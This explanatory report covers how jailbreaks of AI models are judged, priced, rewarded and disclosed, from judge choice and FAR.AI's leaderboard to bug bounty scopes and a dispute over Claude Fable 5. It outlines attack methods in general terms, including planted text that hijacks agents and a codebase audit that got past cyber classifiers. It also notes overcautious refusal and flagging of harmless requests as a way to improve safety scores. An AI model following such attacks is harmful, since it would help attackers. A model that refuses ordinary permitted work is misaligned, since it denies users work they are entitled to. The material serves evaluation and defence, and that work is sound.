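The choice of judge can change the result more than the number of tries. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 60 harmful questions with 11 jailbreak methods and sent the resulting prompts to GPT‑4o mini, an older OpenAI model. They discarded answers that contained stock refusal phrases, such as an apology, and labelled 330 of the others by hand. They counted an answer as a success only if the model understood the harmful question and gave a complete, clear and relevant answer.

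The team then gave the same answers to automated judges from earlier research. Two came from the benchmarks JailbreakRadar and HarmBench, and two others from papers on the PastTense and I‑FSJ attacks. The counts in the table are calculated from the error rates that Huang and colleagues report. The first row shows the results for a simple rule that looks for the same refusal phrases the team used to filter the answers.

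| Judge | Answers counted as successes, out of 330 | Share | Of these, successes by the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 330 | 100% | 73 |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 305 | 92% | 72 |
| PastTense's judge | 138 | 42% | 55 |
| HarmBench's prompted judge | 112 | 34% | 59 |
| Human labels | 73 | 22% | 73 |
| I‑FSJ's judge | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Every row uses the same jailbreak methods and model answers. JailbreakRadar's judge tends to count any answer that agrees to help as a success, even if it gives no help. I‑FSJ's judge first looks for refusals and then uses Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to check whether the answer breaks a safety policy. It found no successes among these disguised answers. A developer who wanted a reassuring result or a researcher who wanted an alarming one could choose a published judge that produced it.

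Even the human labels don't show that the model's help was correct. An answer can be complete, clear and relevant but wrong, and an attacker who followed it would fail. At most 22% of the 330 answers were both complete and correct, and possibly far fewer.

Huang and colleagues built their own judge to deal with the padding in disguised answers. It splits an answer into pieces, discards those that don't bear on the original harmful question, such as the surrounding story, and judges the rest. It agreed with the human labels on 97% of the answers, more than any earlier judge. But the earlier judges were designed for other definitions of success, so the result shows that the new judge applies the team's definition well, not that everyone should adopt that definition.

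The team also used a smaller version of the judge to rescore the 11 methods on 12 models. Some methods did much worse than their inventors had reported. These methods typically reword a request or break it up, sometimes changing it so much that the model answers a different, less harmful question. Smaller models could also seem safer than larger ones because they failed to follow the jailbreak's complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers.

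A strict judge can also miss harm when a model refuses but still reveals part of what the attacker wants. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) addresses this problem with 3,312 tests of GPT‑5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 22.6% when each attack was scored as either a success or a failure, while a weighted score that gave credit for partial leaks was 52.7%. The weighted score combines how often the models leaked information with how serious the leaks were, so it doesn't mean that more than half of the attacks worked.

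Which score is more useful depends on the attacker. A partial answer may give an expert the one step she is missing, but it may not help a novice who needs complete instructions. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the attacker already knows before choosing a judge.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published on 29 July 2026, compares four leading models under nearly the same rules. Its cost figures have become a simple way to describe how the models' safeguards differ. Timm and colleagues ran the tests in four steps.

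1. They collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something such as a persona, 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and six are follow-up messages.
2. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. A program chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.
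3. They tried each combination on eight requests in each domain. If at least four succeeded, they tried it on 24 others, and if at least half of those succeeded, they ran it on the domain's full set of 72.
4. An automated judge gave each answer three scores, for compliance, for relevance, and for how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three.

The first screen saves money and probably rejects few good attacks, because a combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

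| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,200 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,200 if one exists |

Expertise made a larger difference than the choice between the two weaker models. Against Grok, 6.3% of random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The figures for Gemini were 1.8% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model, so an expert who did might do even better.

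The dollar figures assume a different attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, describes a low-effort attacker who picks combinations at random from FAR.AI's toolkit and doesn't learn from failures. This is slightly odd, because the attacker has no skill in choosing attacks but owns a tool that specialists built. Someone without the toolkit would have to build or obtain one, while someone with expertise would need far fewer attempts. Timm and colleagues therefore regard the costs as a relative measure of difficulty for people without the toolkit, not as an absolute price.

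The team calculated the $58 average for Grok by dividing its spending on the model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. According to the announcement, $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but the full report doesn't support this. Most of the random universal jailbreaks worked in only one domain, and none worked in biology. The announcement's $24 figure for cyberattacks is the same kind of average for a single domain.

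The report also estimates more carefully what an attacker would spend before finding the first universal jailbreak. This estimate is roughly the price of an attempt multiplied by the number of combinations the attacker has to try and the number of attempts per combination. It includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably, and accounts for many successful combinations being variants of one idea. By this method, breaking Grok costs $206 in cyber instead of $24, and between $102 and $164 in the other domains where it failed. Breaking Gemini costs between $307 and $581, so the claim that it broke for "under $300" holds only for the simpler average.

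An attacker who tests every combination thoroughly, without a cheap first screen, would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. In every variation the team tried, Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini came next, and the other two models withstood the search. This ranking is therefore much better supported than any particular price.

The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and Sol is a statistical lower bound. For example, if 0.3% of combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random search of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. A tester who finds none in 1,000 tries can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% work, and can convert this into a minimum expected cost. A search ten times as long that also found nothing would give a bound about ten times as high. So the $14,200 depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched, and it doesn't show which of the two models is stronger.

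This also affects the headline of FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The gap between $58 and $14,200 is about 245-fold, but it compares an average from one method with a lower bound from the other. With the more careful method used for both, Grok's median cost across the five domains is $164, and the gap is still at least 87-fold. It could be much larger, because nobody knows the true cost for the stronger models.

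FAR.AI says it doesn't certify the two stronger models as secure, because it tried only a sample of fixed attacks and deliberately held some back. It also acknowledges that it didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped a real attacker, and that the counts for Grok and Gemini may well be too low because the judge missed many successful answers.

The conditions were also slightly less uniform than the press release's "identical conditions" suggests. The team tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three models and with a shorter answer limit, although fewer than 0.1% of cases appeared to be cut off. Fable 5 and Sol ran at a lower reasoning setting in the first stage. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting can't explain why those two models did better.

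FAR.AI also does red-teaming work for leading AI companies, but it names no clients in its announcement or press release. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, used to work at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini did badly. Before publication, FAR.AI shared its findings with all four companies it ranked so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. A developer that pays an evaluator might influence its choice of domains, attacks or thresholds, even if the evaluator counts every success honestly. FAR.AI at least publishes most of these choices.

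### What does announcing the rules prevent?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wants developers to make such choices explicit. Its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) asks a developer to first state what the safeguards must achieve, including the harmful outcomes they should prevent, the attackers and attack scenarios they cover, and the assumptions behind them. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they meet these requirements, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

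The online shop could do this in a few sentences. It might require that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks reveal a customer's address to a stranger who knows the customer's name and order number and is limited to one account and 200 messages. It might also state that it assumes its ordinary software checks identity before making any change to an account. A tester would then know to examine that software as well as the assistant. In the Instagram case, the failure was in a check of this kind.

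If the shop publishes these rules before testing, it can't respond to a successful attack by declaring it out of scope. A tester also can't claim a breach for something the shop never promised to prevent, such as a leaked system prompt. The rules fix the judge, so neither side can choose a convenient way of scoring after seeing a set of answers like Huang and colleagues' 330. They also fix the budget, so a tester can't keep trying until something works and then report only the successful attempt.

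Announcing the rules also lets the defender prepare for the test. Gilmer and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful when people optimise for it. The most successful image defences were essentially optimised for the measure, through training directly against small changes, and they seemed not to protect against other kinds of attack. If an assistant's developer knows that every attack will be a single message, they may neglect long conversations. If they know that a universal jailbreak needs a 75% success rate to count, they may be content if the best attack reaches 70%.

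Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimal standard, a base set of common attacks that models should withstand. It recommends that developers train and filter against combinations of these attacks. Following this advice would make a model safer against them. But if testers then found no universal jailbreaks in a future version of Grok, that result would be weaker evidence of resistance to attacks outside the standard than Fable 5's result in July, because the developer would have known what to prepare for.

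An evaluator can reduce the problem by announcing the threat model but keeping the test prompts private. Scale AI made public 500 of the prompts in *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, and uses private prompts as well to keep the test out of models' training data. This protection may not last, because the developer of a hosted model receives the evaluator's prompts and could look for them in its records. To keep the test secret, evaluators would have to keep writing new prompts.

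A developer can also improve its score on a test of harmful answers by making the assistant refuse more requests of every kind. Scale AI guards against this by pairing each adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reporting how often the model refuses the harmless version. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for an image defence that made more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and so was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Most of the people talking to a shop's assistant are presumably customers, so the shop should check how often a stricter model refuses harmless requests, as well as its score on harmful ones, before paying for it.

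## Which attacks do bug bounties accept?

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in a company's products. The company has to state in advance which findings it will pay for, so a bounty's scope is in effect an announced threat model. Testers can infer from the scope which attacker the company has in mind, what evidence it wants and which attacks it will disregard. OpenAI and Anthropic each run several programmes with different scopes, and the same jailbreak can earn $50,000 from one programme and nothing from another.

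### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has long paid for reports of ordinary software vulnerabilities, and in March 2026 it added a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't involve one. The new program focuses mostly on agents (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak that person's sensitive information. The hijack must work at least half the time. The program also accepts reports of agents misusing OpenAI's website at scale, answers that expose proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans.

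The main attacker in this threat model is a third party who plants text where somebody else's agent will read it. Jailbreaks, such as talking ChatGPT into giving forbidden help, are out of scope. The planted review in the online shop is a closer match, but the programme covers only OpenAI's own products. If the shop had built its assistant on an OpenAI model, the shop would probably have to handle the report itself.

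OpenAI presumably requires 50% reliability so that its staff can reproduce what a tester reports. But an attack that works much less often can still be worthwhile for a criminal. If a planted instruction hijacks one agent in ten and 1,000 agents read it, the attacker gets about 100 victims. The threshold is also imprecise because OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts. In a test of ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would succeed at least five times about 37% of the time.

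OpenAI also excludes ways around its content policy that have no "demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting the model to be rude or to repeat something easy to find with a search engine. It may still reward an unlisted flaw that leads directly to user harm and that OpenAI can take discrete steps to fix. A tester with a serious jailbreak can't easily tell whether this exception could cover it.

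OpenAI has a separate bounty for biology jailbreaks, in which a single prompt has to get five biosafety questions answered. In April 2026, it offered $25,000 for the first success against GPT‑5.5. The prompt had to work in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop application for programming, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT didn't qualify. A real attacker could use a different prompt for each question and learn just as much. The 2025 bounty partly accounted for this by offering a smaller prize of $10,000 for jailbreaks that used several prompts. The 2026 terms leave awards for such partial wins to OpenAI's discretion.

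OpenAI made the biology bounty permanent in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. Since 27 July, the bounty has covered only GPT‑5.6. Testers still have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to talk about what they find.

The rewards for software flaws rose much further in November. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional critical vulnerability can now earn a base payment of up to $100,000, and that bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. A universal jailbreak in biology earns less than a third of that total. A skilled tester deciding what to work on would notice the difference, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cares less about jailbreaks, since one flaw in ChatGPT's code could expose many users' conversations.

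### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic runs a closed programme for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, which manages bounties for others. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new jailbreak that defeats Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the system that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. Accepted testers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free use of a version of the latest model with the same classifiers. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are.

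This attacker has more resources than most real ones, because she pays nothing for queries and Anthropic has authorised her to attack. The programme's current terms mention only biological threats, though it is known for covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and Anthropic named all four when it offered up to $15,000 in 2024. OpenAI's current challenge is also about biosafety, so a universal jailbreak for radiological weapons seems to qualify for neither company's reward.

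Anthropic's separate security bounty covers flaws in its code and infrastructure. The May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, which can be reported by email instead. It also excludes social engineering, which here seems to mean deceiving people, since the same policy forbids testers from tricking Anthropic's staff. Lying to Claude would be excluded anyway, as a jailbreak.

A third programme accepts jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's plan for the programme when the US government lifted its suspension of the model. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block, which testers can use as the threat model.

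Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits requests that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply. It expects to block high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits, until it can better control who has access. The third group carries less risk and overlaps with the safety margin. The fourth is benign work, such as installing patches or analysing logs. A jailbreak that produces working ransomware is therefore a clear failure of the safeguards, and one that only gets a log analysed is minor at most.

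### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI criticise these programmes in an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Those programmes deal with traditional security problems, such as stolen company data or access to another user's account.

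Google directs people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe or as a harmful action but get no acknowledgement. A second form lets users report unlawful content, with a warning that Google may not act on the report. Neither has room to explain how a jailbreak works, which an engineer would need to know to stop it.

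SpaceXAI asks people to report problems with its models by emailing a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A report this serious is a fair test of whether anyone reads the emails, though one unanswered email doesn't establish how the company treats reports in general.

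Google has no jailbreak programme, but Google DeepMind got the same grade for risk assessment as OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, gave all three a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The category covers much more than reporting channels, so Google may have made up for the missing programme elsewhere.

| Programme | Attacker assumed | Accepted evidence | Excluded attacks | Payment | Confidentiality |
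|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Mainly a third party who plants text for someone else's agent | For a hijacked agent, harm or a data leak at least half the time | Jailbreaks; policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | Rewards, but the announcement gives no amounts | The announcement gives no terms |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | A user seeking dangerous biological information | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's set challenge | Narrow jailbreaks, except as partial wins; older models | $50,000 | NDA |
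| Anthropic's closed programme | A skilled user with free queries | A universal jailbreak that gets detailed, accurate answers to secret biological questions | Narrow jailbreaks; software flaws | Up to $35,000 | NDA, which still applies after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | A user seeking help with cyberattacks from Fable 5 | A potential cyber jailbreak, for Anthropic to review | Jailbreaks on other subjects | None | No NDA; the tester agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic |
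| Anthropic's security bounty | An intruder in Anthropic's systems | A reproducible flaw with a working demonstration | Jailbreaks; harmful content; social engineering | For software flaws only | Silence until Anthropic gives written confirmation |
| Vulnerability programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | An intruder after data or accounts | Software flaws | Jailbreaks and other content problems | None for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |

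### Where should a researcher send a jailbreak?

Suppose a researcher finds one prompt that makes models from all five companies answer detailed questions about biological weapons. If OpenAI accepts her into its biology bounty and the prompt defeats the challenge on GPT‑5.6, she earns $50,000 and is not allowed to discuss it. The same prompt is out of scope for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

Anthropic's closed programme could pay her up to $35,000, again in return for her silence. Its security bounty would refer her to the email address, and its cyber programme would presumably reject her prompt because it is about biology. She could give Google feedback with a thumbs-down button. Meta's vulnerability programme wouldn't accept the report, and SpaceXAI might send her the same automated reply that Barton-Cooper got.

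In theory, she could collect a total of $85,000 from OpenAI and Anthropic. But once she has given the prompt to one of them, the NDA may stop her from reporting it to the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements leave this legally unclear. If she can't report it elsewhere, other companies whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak remain exposed. Anthropic's security bounty is clearer and lets testers report similar flaws to other organisations.

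If the prompt made Fable 5 write ransomware instead, Anthropic would pay her nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that its cyber programme lets anyone submit without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish on a date agreed with Anthropic. They attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension rather than to a lower risk from cyber jailbreaks. Another possible reason is that defenders can use public information about cyberattacks to patch their systems, while the details of a biological weapon would do little to help the public protect itself.

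Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who refuses an NDA has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak. This is too strong for Anthropic, whose security policy gives an email address for reports, but the address offers much less than a proper programme. In the same policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue testers who follow the rules, but these promises concern vulnerabilities in its systems. It's unclear whether they also protect someone who tests Claude by asking about pathogens.

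### Can a company fix a jailbreak?

Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it launched its first bounty in 2023. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to submit them through a separate form.

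The argument has some force. A programmer can fix a missing identity check by adding it, but a developer who blocks one jailbreak may find that a reworded version still gets through. If the company paid for each wording, testers could keep submitting variants, and the company would need expensive specialists to judge whether the answers were dangerous.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If so, a report can quickly lead to a useful fix, even though new classes will keep appearing. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show how well these defences hold up against an attacker who knows about them, so it is unclear whether such a fix does more than briefly delay attackers.

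But a company can benefit from a report even without a permanent fix. It can search its records for other people using the same technique, close their accounts, or restrict the model while building a better classifier. Anthropic may even rate a jailbreak as more severe if there is no quick remedy. Google's argument therefore seems to be a better reason not to pay for every jailbreak than to have no proper way of reporting them.

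OpenAI and Anthropic also limit the number of payments by reserving the full reward for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic requires them to be new as well, so testers can't earn a steady income from small variations. The disadvantage is that the companies pay little or nothing for narrow jailbreaks, some of which are also dangerous.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

In the paid programmes, the company that built the model also judges the submissions. OpenAI's criterion is fairly clear, since a prompt must get all five answers, but OpenAI still decides whether an answer is good enough. Anthropic pays according to its "sole criteria and discretion", and testers don't see the rubric.

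Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, and so have a reason to play down a successful attack. Different companies can also rate the same jailbreak very differently. Drawing on Gleave's first-hand experience, they write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetable for fixing them.

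They want companies to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. A tester who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, which would appear in published statistics. A company that regularly marked findings down would then damage its reputation.

Testers have the opposite incentive, since a higher grade means more money and attention. Both authors also have a stake in the outcome, because Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments. An independent appeal is still reasonable, because it would limit exaggeration by both the company and testers. Publishing the rubric is harder in biology than in most fields, because explaining exactly which answers are dangerous could tell an attacker which steps to ask about. The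 company might have to publish the general criteria and show the examples only to vetted experts.

Fear of liability may also discourage companies from responding to reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that written records of a model's risks could help someone sue the developer for negligence. A company that acknowledges a jailbreak creates such a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer this as a possible reason for silence, alongside disorganisation and understaffed safety teams, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular unanswered email.

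### How long should a jailbreak stay secret?

There is a good case for keeping a jailbreak secret while it still works, because anyone who reads about it can use it, and a later fix can't undo the harm from an answer about weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and consider social media an unsafe place to report a powerful jailbreak. They object to confidentiality agreements with no end date. Anthropic forbids testers in its closed programme to disclose "even resolved" jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's agreement for GPT‑5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

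Anthropic keeps all the data that testers submit and can publish it, but the testers aren't allowed to describe what they tried or how close they came. When Anthropic announces that a bounty found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, as it did for Fable 5, readers can't tell from the announcement whether the testers disagreed with the result.

Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that in 2027 Anthropic will shorten its deadline for disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaws. The company aims to share details of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities after 30 days, and of others after 45, unless it has a compelling security reason to wait.

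The comparison is imperfect because a patched program no longer has the flaw, whereas a published jailbreak may still work on other companies' models or help someone write a variant. But if AI helps people rediscover software flaws, it may help them rediscover jailbreaks too, and then secrecy protects the public for less time. These considerations could justify a longer deadline for jailbreaks, but not the lack of any deadline.

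Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether a fix has lasted. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an unsigned news item from December, reports a security researcher's claim that Anthropic marked one of his jailbreaks as resolved but the same prompts later worked again on Claude. He also says the company didn't answer his messages. The item gives little evidence beyond the researcher's word. If he is right, the public learned of the problem only because he was free to talk about it, whereas a tester in the closed programme would have needed Anthropic's permission.

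Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. Testers could also inform governments and any other company whose models have the same weakness. Under older cybersecurity norms, researchers kept a flaw quiet for a few months and could still warn affected parties privately. The current terms may already be keeping some testers away. One Hacker News user wrote that the GPT‑5.5 bounty was in their area of interest but that the NDA was "a lot to ask".

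### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would work in four steps.

1. It would accept reports all year round and check who the submitters are.
2. It would grade each report on a standard scale, with outside specialists to confirm that the answers are really dangerous.
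3. It would notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the problem.
4. It would then help the researcher to publish, pay a reward from a fund that the companies finance, and release statistics on how often each model fails and how quickly its developer responds.

The researcher with the biological prompt would need to send it only once. SpaceXAI and Google would receive it along with OpenAI and Anthropic, and she wouldn't have to choose between collecting a reward and warning the other companies.

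The model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws among affected companies since 1988. CERT/CC's public notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that affected several companies' services. An outside body can therefore coordinate at least some jailbreak reports, although a notice doesn't oblige anyone to fix anything.

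A clearinghouse would be a target for thieves and spies because it would hold working jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects. It might also be less independent than its founders hoped, since the companies would fund the rewards and help write the grading scale. The companies can already share some information under an agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, since outsiders can't otherwise judge whether a clearinghouse would add much.

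Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon have built a small part of the system, an open-source tool called FLARE-AI. Released in July 2026, it sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Researchers who don't know whom to contact at a company can use it to reach CERT/CC, which has long experience of finding the right people. The tool doesn't pay them and can't make a company reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on laboratories choosing to take part, and they name none that had done so by August.

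## How serious is a given jailbreak?

A clearinghouse that graded jailbreak reports would need an agreed scale of severity. No such scale existed in June 2026, when Amazon, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Because of the disagreement, users lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

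### What did Anthropic promise at launch?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In April it had limited an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a similar group until it could build stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that by June the company was "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

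Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks in the company's own tests. An outside partner also sent Fable harmful requests about planning an attack, evading defences, or developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It also says that Fable performs about as well on cyber tasks as the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, because Opus answers when a classifier blocks a request.

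A footnote to the announcement defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". Minor jailbreaks work only in very limited contexts, or take extra effort to adapt to each new situation. Anthropic warned that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak. It didn't say how it would respond to minor ones or how much harm they could do.

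### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Amazon's researchers had written a report on jailbreaking Anthropic's new model, and the sources described the abilities the researchers unlocked as a threat to national security. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's motive isn't obvious, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

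An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned an unspecified national security threat. Both accounts could be true, but the official's suggests that Anthropic had more warning.

The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic. It placed both models under export controls, which are rules on who may receive a technology. No foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who had a script sending Fable a short message every minute, got an error at 9:59 p.m. Eastern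 time. In a client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The public record of what each party thought is uneven.

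| Party | Position | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Models at Mythos's level pose a national security risk that other models don't, and Anthropic didn't take the jailbreak seriously | An unnamed official and an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking, both in Axios |
| Amazon | Governments often ask for its advice on security risks, and it doesn't share the details | A spokesperson's statement to Axios |
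| Anthropic | The jailbreak was narrow, and weaker models could give the same help | Its posts of 12 and 30 June |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce | Fable's old and new safeguards are both extraordinarily strong | Anthropic's post of 30 June only |
| Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security | The researchers asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and the government's response was out of proportion | Her remarks to Axios, after Anthropic had given her the report |

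Moussouris is the only outside reviewer in these accounts who read the report and commented under her own name. Anthropic chose to show it to her, which calls for some caution, but misdescribing it would hurt her reputation. She discusses what the researchers asked and whether defenders need such answers, but not the comparison with weaker models, so that comparison rests on Anthropic's account alone.

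CAISI's view is also second-hand, and one article overstates what Anthropic reported. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified Anthropic's success rate for its new classifier, but Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were strong.

### Did the jailbreak give an attacker anything new?

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate how to exploit a vulnerability.

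Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. It reports that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If this is right, the researchers gained little by getting past Fable's classifier. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block, and it could do everything that Fable did in the report.

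However, the comparison covers only what Fable produced in the report. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If Amazon's prompts got requests past the classifiers, the same prompts might have let Fable find flaws in a harder codebase that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test on harder targets, and it doesn't give the prompts or the number of attempts.

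The official's remark to Axios about Mythos makes most sense as a concern about access of this kind. Someone who worries about what the model could do with its classifiers bypassed won't be very reassured that the first few answers were ordinary. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its output, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. The official had an answer, since the administration was applying the standard only to models at or above Mythos's level. But neither the official nor the government's letter, as Anthropic describes it, identified a harmful answer from the jailbreak.

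Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through at random, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 blocked attempts on one account would be easy to notice. But the 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and an attacker could try a different one.

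The improved classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. At launch, the safeguards had sent a request to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Programmers whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer from Opus, so a false alarm means a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

### Which cyber requests should the classifiers block?

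After Fable's return, Anthropic published its four categories of cyber requests, with examples of each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Spyware; sabotage of water or transport systems; hiding from antivirus software; hijacking internet traffic | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
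| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Writing secure code; fixing known flaws; taking malware apart to study it; training staff | Allow, although some false alarms will occur |

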